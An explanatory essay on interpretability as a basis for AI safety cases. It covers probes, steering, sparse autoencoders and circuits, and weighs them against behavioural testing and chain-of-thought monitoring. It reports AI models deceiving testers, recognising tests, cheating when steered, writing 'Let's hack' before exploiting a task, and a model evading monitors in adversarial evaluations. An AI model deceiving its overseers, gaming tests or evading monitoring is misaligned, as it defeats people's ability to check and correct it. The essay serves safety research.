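# Relying on interpretability for AI safety: the assumptions behind the strategy

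## Neurons, features, circuits and the tools for reading them

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The usual alternative is behavioural methods, also called black-box methods, which judge a model by its inputs and outputs, for example by scoring its answers to questions. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify a model's internal parts and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Researchers developed it on image-recognition networks in the 2010s and began applying it to language models around 2021. Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on interpretability to determine whether a model can be trusted, and judging those plans requires a basic understanding of what the tools measure.

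### Why a model is opaque when every number is visible

A large language model takes in text split into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and computes which token probably comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and much of it happens in neurons. A neuron takes numbers from earlier in the stack, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input, change with every text. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's.

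Anyone who holds the model's files can print every weight and record every activation, but the numbers come without labels. Programmers write each step of ordinary software for a reason, but nobody wrote the steps of a language model. Developers choose the design and the training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of weights until the predictions improve. Any method for arithmetic or geography that ends up in the weights is there because it reduced the error. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University makes the same point with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing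 how it works.

A method that grew in this way need not resemble the one a person would use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to do clock-face arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers understood its method only in retrospect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. Asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the one. That description is another output, and it can differ from the computation that produced the answer. The same is true of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

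### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

If every neuron stood for one concept, reading a model would be slow but simple in principle. Early work on image models gave some encouragement. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads.

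They also discuss a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until a neuron responds strongly, indicates that this neuron responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle shape or other trait they share. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

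Connections between neurons are hard to interpret when each neuron has several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links between concepts, as Olah and colleagues point out.

Researchers therefore look for a better unit than the neuron, and the usual candidate is the feature, a pattern in a model's activations taken to stand for one concept. In most work the pattern is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons such as "0.6 of neuron 12 plus 0.8 of neuron 40". The feature is active to the degree that the activations match this combination. A neuron with a single clear meaning is the special case where the combination contains only that neuron. The idea is useful, but Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

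The leading explanation for why features would fail to correspond to individual neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. These directions are good enough as long as few concepts are present at once. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by finding wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together.

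Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is a disputed hypothesis, and such neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no directions overlap.

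### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property. Suppose the property is whether a text is in French. A researcher runs thousands of texts through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, labels each text as French or not, and fits the weights *w* and the offset *b* in

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

so that ŷ comes out near 1 for the French texts and near 0 for the others. The function g only squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A probe thus takes in activations and, during training, labels. It gives out a score for each new text.

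A probe's good score on texts outside the training set shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that activations can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. A more powerful probe makes this problem worse because it may compute the information itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use, which is one reason researchers often prefer the plain weighted sum above.

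A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence of absence, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. A probe also finds only what its maker thought to label. And because a layer has so many activations to fit, the probe may learn an accidental pattern in the training texts. The French probe might turn out to detect accented letters, and nobody would notice until it was tested on another language that uses them, such as Portuguese.

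### Steering

Steering means changing activations during a run to see how behaviour changes. In its simplest form the researcher takes the direction *d* of some feature, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds it to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

The rest of the model then runs as usual. A negative α suppresses the feature. Steering requires a running model, a direction and a strength, and it produces altered text or altered next-token probabilities to compare with an unsteered run.

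The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of one of Anthropic's models in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei recounts that the model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes a later experiment that bears more directly on safety. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a test and raised the activations that corresponded to desperation, and the model began to cheat.

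Activation patching is a closely related method in which the researcher copies activations from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component contributes to the difference between the two answers. The test can't show which components handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

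These experiments show that changing a pattern *can* change behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on the pattern in ordinary use, because a large enough change may put the activations in a state that no real text would produce, and that alone may cause strange behaviour. A component can matter even if disabling it has no effect, because some networks have backup components that take over. Steering also doesn't explain how the change in activations leads to the output.

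### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who wants to steer needs a direction, and a probe supplies one only for a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It has two parts:

Encoder: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

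Decoder: x̂ = Df + b

Here *x* is the set of activations from one layer. The encoder turns it into *f*, which has one number for each feature on the list. ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features can be fully off. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from *f* alone. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

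Loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activity of the features. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

An invented example shows how the two terms work together. A layer with two neurons has to store three concepts. It represents cats with the direction (1, 0), cars with (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges with (−0.5, −0.87). Activations are given as differences from the offset *b*, so they can be negative. The encoder uses the same three directions, *c* is zero and λ is 0.1.

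A text about cats produces the activations (2, 0). Multiplying these by each direction gives 2 for cats, −1 for cars and −1 for bridges, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so *f* is (2, 0, 0). The decoder rebuilds 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), the error is zero, and the loss is the penalty alone, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The values (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but with a penalty of 0.5. Both would have zero loss without the penalty, which makes training favour (2, 0, 0), where only the cat feature is active.

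If a text contains both cats and cars, each at strength 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns about 0.5 each for cats and cars, half the correct values, and zero for bridges. The squared error is about 0.25. In this example, overlapping storage causes no error when one concept appears at a time, but it makes the encoder underestimate both strengths when two appear together. Real layers have far more neurons, so the overlaps can be much smaller.

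Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model. The SAEs ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features. Anthropic later found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

An SAE produces a list of directions and, for any text, shows which few are active. A person or another AI model then reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label, which can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people read dramatically different meanings into the same directions depending on which collection of texts the passages came from. (Other tools have a language model turn activations into words directly.) The SAE's loss does not depend on what the model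 goes on to write, so an SAE describes activations but not what later layers do with them. It also leaves out whatever part of the activations it fails to rebuild. Researchers dispute whether the features it finds are the units in which the model computes.

### Circuits: from Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of the model's computation. The car neuron that draws on wheels below and windows above belongs to a small circuit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard example in a language model. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from similar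 sentences in its training data.

To find out, the Anthropic researchers first built a stand-in for the model by replacing its neurons with 30 million features from a relative of the SAE that reproduces what the neurons contribute to the computation. They used the stand-in to draw an attribution graph for this one prompt, a diagram in which each node is an active feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature affects another. They pruned the weak nodes and arrows and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" lead to "say Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

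The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by steering Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give endings that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

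*ADAG* (2026), which presents a way to describe such graphs automatically, repeats the exercise on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1%. Many other groups in the graph had almost no effect, even some with plausible labels. When "western state capitals" was steered, for example, "Austin" still had a probability of 96.5%.

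Lindsey and colleagues also chose the Dallas case from among their successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

### Correlate, cause and full explanation

Claims about a model's internals vary in strength, and the Dallas prompt can illustrate each kind. A probe that read "Texas" from Haiku's activations with near-perfect accuracy would have found a correlate of the concept, a pattern that is present when the concept is. Any mention of Dallas might produce this pattern, whether or not the model uses it to answer.

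In the swap experiment, researchers changed the pattern and the model wrote "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that the pattern causally influences the model's output on this prompt. A probe alone can't show that, but the result covers only one step in one sentence.

A full explanation would account for the whole computation. For the Dallas prompt, it would have to include how much the shortcut contributes, how the attention layers direct information to the last word (which the attribution graph takes as given), and the part of the activity that the 30 million features fail to reproduce. Sharkey and colleagues list measures of how close a circuit comes to this: faithfulness (how closely the circuit matches the behaviour of the entire network), completeness (whether anything outside the circuit matters to the task) and minimality (whether anything inside it is unnecessary). They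 also cite work in which circuits matched the model well on average over a set of inputs but poorly on individual ones. By their own, much higher standard, someone who understands a network's mechanisms should be able to use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

The difference matters most for a property like deception. A probe for deception may respond as strongly when the model summarises a novel about a con man as when it deceives a user. Sharkey and colleagues expect features that merely recognise deception to be hard to separate from mechanisms that cause it, though they add that an alarm that catches both still helps to catch the second kind. If steering along the probe's direction made the model lie more, that would be evidence of a cause. Neither the probe's response nor the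 steering result would rule out another mechanism for deception elsewhere in the network that the probe doesn't detect and nobody has thought to steer. To say that a model contains no such mechanism, researchers would need something much closer to a full explanation of the model.

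## What it means for a safety strategy to depend on interpretability

Many developers can argue that a model is safe without proving that it contains no mechanism for deception. They can use a safety case, among other formats. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a claim about how safe a system is. The top-level claim might be that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Smaller claims support it, and test results and other evidence support those. Cars and aircraft have engineering standards that set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

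### The removal test

A safety case depends on interpretability if its conclusion lacks enough support without the interpretability evidence. To test this, a reviewer notes the conclusion and the confidence that the decision requires, sets aside everything researchers learned from the model's internals, and checks whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion with that much confidence.

The conclusion has to stay the same throughout. If a developer loses its probe results and weakens its claim from "safe to release" to "safe to try out in-house", the original case has failed. The reviewer also has to cross out indirect uses of interpretability. For example, researchers might steer a model so that it stops treating a test as a test, then record its behaviour. Without the steering, that record would be an ordinary test result and would carry only that much weight.

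The removal test applies to an argument, so a model can be safe even if its safety case fails. The test also doesn't measure effort, since a company may employ fifty interpretability researchers and publish a hundred pages of their findings alongside a safety case that would hold without those findings.

A safety case can rely on interpretability to three degrees. Interpretability is a useful addition if the conclusion still holds without the interpretability evidence, perhaps with a little less confidence. It is a necessary part if the conclusion fails without that evidence but other evidence still supports much of the argument. It is the main route if nothing else supports the central claim. A case depends on interpretability when it is a necessary part or the main route.

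Three invented cases show how the test works. They use categories from *Safety Cases* (2024), which sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), its safeguards prevent it from causing one (control), it could do great harm but behaves well (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers say it is safe (deference).

In the inability case, a firm wants to release a small model that sorts customers' emails and argues that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Security specialists spent weeks training the model on attack tasks, and it still failed nearly all the easy ones. Researchers also used a probe to look for signs that the model was hiding its skill and found none. The probe is useful additional evidence, but if the reviewer crosses it out, the specialists' results still show that the model lacks the skill.

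In the control case, a firm lets a much stronger model write code for the firm's own servers. The model could sabotage them, so the firm limits its permissions, has engineers review changes to critical systems, and runs a second model that reads every change. The firm requires its safeguards to stop at least 98 out of 100 acts of sabotage staged by a red team, a group whose job is to defeat them. These three safeguards stop 92 on their own and 99 when a probe on the model's activations also raises alarms. The conclusion fails without the probe, so interpretability is a necessary part of this case. The other safeguards still stop most of the sabotage, though, and the firm might be able to meet the requirement without the probe if it hired more reviewers and wrote a new case.

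In the trustworthiness case, a firm wants a model to run a power grid, with authority to act faster than any operator could step in. The model is clearly able to do harm, and no safeguard would be quick enough to stop it, so the firm argues that the model has no aim that would lead it to misuse its position. The model behaved well in thousands of trials, but the firm concedes that a model with such an aim would have behaved just as well. The firm's argument therefore depends mainly on interpretability work, in which researchers traced the model's decisions through its circuits and found no such aim.

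Dependence can also be indirect. In a deference case, the firm may never look inside the new model. But if it trusts its AI adviser because researchers inspected the adviser's internals, the case fails when the reviewer removes that inspection from the evidence.

A firm can become more dependent on interpretability without deciding to. *Safety Cases* lists its categories of argument in order of how powerful the AI is, starting with inability. If the successor to the email model turns out to be good at cyberattacks, the firm can no longer argue inability and has to argue control or trustworthiness instead. A probe that was a useful addition may then become necessary. Anthropic has published sketches of arguments for models at AI Safety Level 4, a capability tier in its safety policy, and one relies on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic presents the sketches as hypothetical examples, not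 as policies or predictions.

### Five premises of the main route

A plan that makes interpretability the main route to safety works only if five premises are true:

- Need: methods that leave a model's internals aside cannot settle whether an advanced model is safe.
- Legibility: people can understand the internals in terms that bear on safety, either directly or through tools they have good reason to trust.
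- Scale: the methods that give this understanding keep working as models grow and their designs change.
- Coverage: the understanding, which will be partial, is enough to support a verdict of safety.
- Timing: the tools reach this standard before developers deploy the models that require them.

If the legibility, scale, coverage or timing premise is false, developers cannot use interpretability to determine in time whether a model is safe. It would be much better if only the need premise were false, because developers could then establish safety in some other way and would not have to rely mainly on interpretability, however well it worked.

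The plan rests on a conjunction, so its probability can be low even when each premise is likely. Suppose that need has a probability of 0.8, that legibility has a probability of 0.8 if need is true, that scale has a probability of 0.8 if both of those are true, and so on down the list. The probability that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Someone who thought each premise was four times as likely to be true as false, given the ones before it, should still expect the plan to fail. The remaining two-thirds of the probability covers two different outcomes. With probability 0.2, the need premise is false and other methods are enough. The most likely of the three outcomes, with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 0.47, is that the need premise is true but at least one of the others is false. In that case,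 neither behaviour nor interpretability can show that the model is safe.

The multiplication is valid because each 0.8 is the probability that a premise is true given that the earlier ones are. If 0.8 were the probability of each premise on its own, the probability that all five are true would depend on how they are related. It would be 0.8 if the premises were always either all true or all false, and zero if no two could be false together, because the five 0.2 chances of failure would add up to 1.

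Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small piece of a real safety-case template. The claim that a developer would notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days depended on seven components, including that monitoring would detect the attack within a day and that the shutdown would take at most a day. With made-up but plausible confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the components, the product was about 0.17. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component. For five premises, the figure is about 99%.

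Barrett and colleagues also warn against taking such results literally. Components are rarely independent, since several of them may depend on the same budget and staff. A more thorough safety case has more steps and so tends to get a lower score, so a critic could make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps. The figure of 0.33 is therefore not a forecast, and any rival to interpretability has premises of its own that should be examined in the same way. In practice, a defender of the main route has to be very confident about all five premises, and a separate argument for the same conclusion may help more than a small improvement to one of them.

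Amodei would object that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. This is true of diagnosis and a good reason to do the research, but a decision to deploy has a threshold. In the power-grid case, researchers who had traced half of the model's decisions would have learned a lot, yet the firm would still have no grounds for saying that the harmful aim is absent.

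### The case that behaviour is weak evidence

The argument for the need premise starts with training, which Amodei argues could produce an ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power without anyone intending either. Developers look for these traits by interacting with the model, but a deceptive model would try to answer as an honest one would. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He grants that the questioner may learn something from how the suspect answers, but considers the method obviously unreliable.

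A calculation with invented numbers makes the point more exact. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is deceptive. A trustworthy model would pass a safety test 99% of the time. A deceptive one that understands what the test is for would pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is deceptive becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

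The test has lowered the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is flawed from 10% to 9.6%. Running it a hundred times may not help much, because a model that recognizes the test once will probably recognize it again. If the suspected flaw were carelessness, which a model has no reason to hide, a flawed model might pass only 20% of the time, and a pass would cut the probability from 10% to about 2%.

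The argument thus supports treating behaviour as weak evidence only when a model has both a reason and the ability to conceal a flaw. That ability depends partly on whether the model can tell a test from real use, which researchers have begun to measure. For most other faults, such as factual errors or clumsy code, ordinary testing works as well as it does for other software.

Amodei adds that opacity makes it hard to prove that a model *is* deceptive. Researchers cannot observe a deceitful thought as it happens, so they have to rely on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Interpretability might therefore prove deception where behavioural evidence could not. Proving deception also requires much less than ruling it out. One clear case of a model planning to deceive its developers would be enough to stop a release.

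### A double standard, and better methods

In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against a view he had once held, that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The view starts from the plausible idea that a clever model can fake its answers more easily than its internal processing. Nanda argued that its defenders hold behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Interpretability tools also miss things, researchers have no known correct explanations to check theirs against, and it is hard to prove that something is absent from a model. A capable model might even learn to make its internals harder to read.

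Nanda also thought that behavioural methods, despite their flaws, might achieve a lot if testers strengthened them. Testers can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting the copies coordinate, and look for contradictions. They can also set up situations that tempt the model to reveal its goals, or train it further to be more forthcoming. Such methods would lower the deceptive model's 95% pass rate in the calculation above, though nobody knows by how much.

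He did not dispute the need premise. He agreed that behavioural methods could not give high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people, and he expected that interpretability could not either unless there were major breakthroughs. The outcome in which neither gives high reliability had a probability of 0.47 in the earlier example. He rejected the step from "behaviour cannot settle the question" to "interpretability can", which requires the other four premises.

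Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He worked through Nanda's list of twenty proposed uses of interpretability and concluded that for most of them "it is probably better to do it without it". One proposed use was to predict what future models will be able to do, and the list's example was a sudden improvement during training in models' ability to copy patterns. Segerie replied that researchers discover such jumps by measuring performance, and that interpretability only explains them afterwards. Another use was to audit models before release, but auditors at the time judged what the models wrote, and interpretability had not helped to find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules. In response to the proposal to use interpretability to set industry norms, he cited a paper with fifty recommendations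 for AI laboratories, none of which mentioned interpretability.

Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found a deceptive model, ordinary prompting would probably have contributed more than interpretability. He also doubted that researchers could make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one, because a feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. He cited safety researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a model may behave well only because it reasons that good behaviour benefits it while someone is watching. Such a model need not have a plan to seize power, just as a robot that cleans a factory need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. Inspecting its current thoughts would then reveal no such plan, although the model might still seize power if it had the chance.

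One reader replied that Segerie was judging basic research by the wrong standard, because Galileo could not have listed the practical uses of astronomy and nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research at all. Unforeseen benefits may be a good reason to fund interpretability, but a reviewer deciding now whether to approve a model cannot count them as evidence in a safety case.

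The same reader made a stronger point about Segerie's preference for systems that are safe by design. He argued that people have to understand what goes on inside a network before they can design it to be safe. If he is right, interpretability might be necessary for building safe models even if it never showed whether a finished model was safe.

Segerie's critique is partly a judgement about the tools of 2023. In a later review of the essay, he said that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he had been too pessimistic about progress. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that outperformed older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. His case is strong for uses where a behavioural method does the same job. It is weaker for the use that matters most to the main route, because prompting reveals deception only when it shows in the model's responses,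 and the need premise concerns models where it doesn't. For those models, Segerie proposed keeping AI systems reasoning in plain English and reading what they write.

### Written reasoning as a substitute

Segerie expected that the first AI systems able to carry out a catastrophic plan would have to write much of it down, and that reading this text would be far easier than probing the systems' internals. He put the probability that such systems would reason in largely understandable text at about 60%, while the researcher who had proposed this hypothesis put it at 20%.

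*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea in detail. Nanda co-wrote it with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. The monitor reads text that the model produces, so it counts as a behavioural method, and a safety case that rests on it would survive the removal test.

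Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and this text may reveal more than the final answer because of how developers train the models. In the simplest form of this training, the developer rewards correct answers and ignores how the model reached them. This puts pressure on the model to make its answers look good, but no direct pressure to do the same for its reasoning. An intention it has learned to keep out of its answers may therefore still show up in its reasoning.

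There is also a structural reason. As a transformer computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which a model may have even on tasks it could do silently. Monitoring that relies on propensity is less robust, since a future model might stop writing down steps when it doesn't need to.

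So far, models have often been candid in their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which a model wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in its task, and others in which a model explained that it was obeying malicious instructions on a website. Researchers have also learned from this text when a model suspected it was being tested. In the terrorist comparison, the developer can now read the notes the suspect made while preparing his answer, as well as the answer itself.

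A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, however. Claude's explanation that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 did not match what the network had computed. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its activations, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning. They add that when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. They recommend monitoring as a supplement to other safety research.

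They also expect that developers could lose this source of information through ordinary choices in training and design. Heavier training on final answers might let the text drift from readable English. If developers grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite, it may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. New architectures might let models do more of their reasoning in activations, without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive way to watch for such losses. In this method, a capable language model rates how legible the written reasoning is and how fully it covers the steps to the answer.

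Both concerns came up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times and so allow more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

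OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. These findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how Astra behaves in normal use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. A developer could therefore have a better-behaved model but be less able to confirm that it behaves better. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

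A safety case built on written reasoning would also depend on several conditions holding at once: dangerous actions must require written reasoning, the text must be understandable and reasonably complete, the monitor must detect what matters, and all of this must remain true of the next model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that building a robust case of this kind would require significant technical advances. Among other things, developers would need to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe using only the reasoning it can do without writing anything down.

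Interpretability could help with some of this. Korbak and colleagues suggest using methods that look inside the model to check whether the words a monitor treats as important also matter there. If a developer needed that check to trust the monitor, the safety case would depend on interpretability, although the main evidence would still be text.

The need premise is therefore stronger after Astra than it was in 2025, when Korbak and colleagues could describe written reasoning as a promising but fragile opportunity. It is still not established. Astra's results concern one model under adversarial instructions, and a developer who cannot verify a model's aims may still be able to limit what the model can do, as the firm in the control case did. Such limits are not enough in cases like the power grid, where the firm wants to give the model authority that nobody can take back in time. The firm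 can then look for evidence inside the model or decide not to give it control of the grid.

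## What Anthropic has said it wants from interpretability

Anthropic has worked on mechanistic interpretability since its founding and has described its hopes for the research several times since 2023. Some of the uses it hopes for would make a safety case depend almost completely on interpretability, while others would only add to the evidence a developer already has.

### A code review for neural networks

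Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the pessimistic ones, no method works and developers must not build very advanced AI. The intermediate scenarios range from "medium-easy", where developers can make a lot of progress by improving existing methods, to "medium-hard", where success at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet".

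Interpretability was therefore the main route in one group of scenarios and a smaller part of the plan in the others. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so they don't show how heavily the whole plan relied on interpretability. The company described its research as a portfolio and called interpretability "a big, risky bet" within it. It also said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

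The argument for the bet is an early version of the need premise. Anthropic was also working on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and on process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following good steps, not just for reaching the right result. If these methods succeeded, Anthropic expected to have models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, including "honeypots" that tempt a model to misbehave. Such results could mean that alignment was easy, or that the model was pretending to be aligned, which would be one of the worst situations to be in. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. On this view, better training makes interpretability more necessary, because once a model passes every test, its developers have only its internals left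 to examine.

Anthropic hoped that researchers would eventually translate a network into algorithms people can understand and then do something like a "code review", which would either identify unsafe aspects of the model or "provide strong guarantees of safety". Finding a flaw is much easier than ruling flaws out, but interpretability would become the main way to approve a model only if it could provide those guarantees.

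### Olah's claim about every input

Two months later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what such a guarantee might look like. In this informal note, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents an ambitious "north star" for the company's interpretability research. For safety, he would like to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie".

Machine learning rarely produces claims of this kind. Its results are usually averages over a set of inputs, whereas "never" covers every input, including those unlike any in the tests. Suppose a model lies in one conversation out of a million. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would find no lies about 99.9% of the time. If the model then held ten million conversations a day, it would lie in about ten of them.

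Nobody can try every input, but Olah suggested that researchers might be able to go through every feature. A complete list of features could let them reason about everything the model does, even in situations no tester thought of. They would first have to solve superposition and make the methods work on very large models. He thought it might be enough to rule out "deliberate" failures, though he didn't know how to define these formally. If the idea worked, it would be the purest case of the main route, since the guarantee would come from the model's internals, without any behavioural tests. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

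He also set a higher standard of proof than most interpretability work requires. He wanted claims about a model to rest on features and circuits, because researchers who start with a plausible hypothesis can easily find false support for it. For example, a probe may find a "dog head" in a layer of an image model that has no dog-head feature yet, only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. The probe succeeds because these parts predict a dog's head very well.

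Olah accepted that AI systems might have to do much of the analysis, but he preferred analysis that people could do themselves. If one AI system audits another, the developer needs a reason to trust the auditor. Olah warned that many of the ways around this problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. That would remove much of its value as extra evidence.

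### The brain scan

By April 2025, the stated aim was closer to diagnosis than to proof. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hoped eventually to give an advanced model a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. His list included tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He thought these scans would probably be "a key part" of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4.

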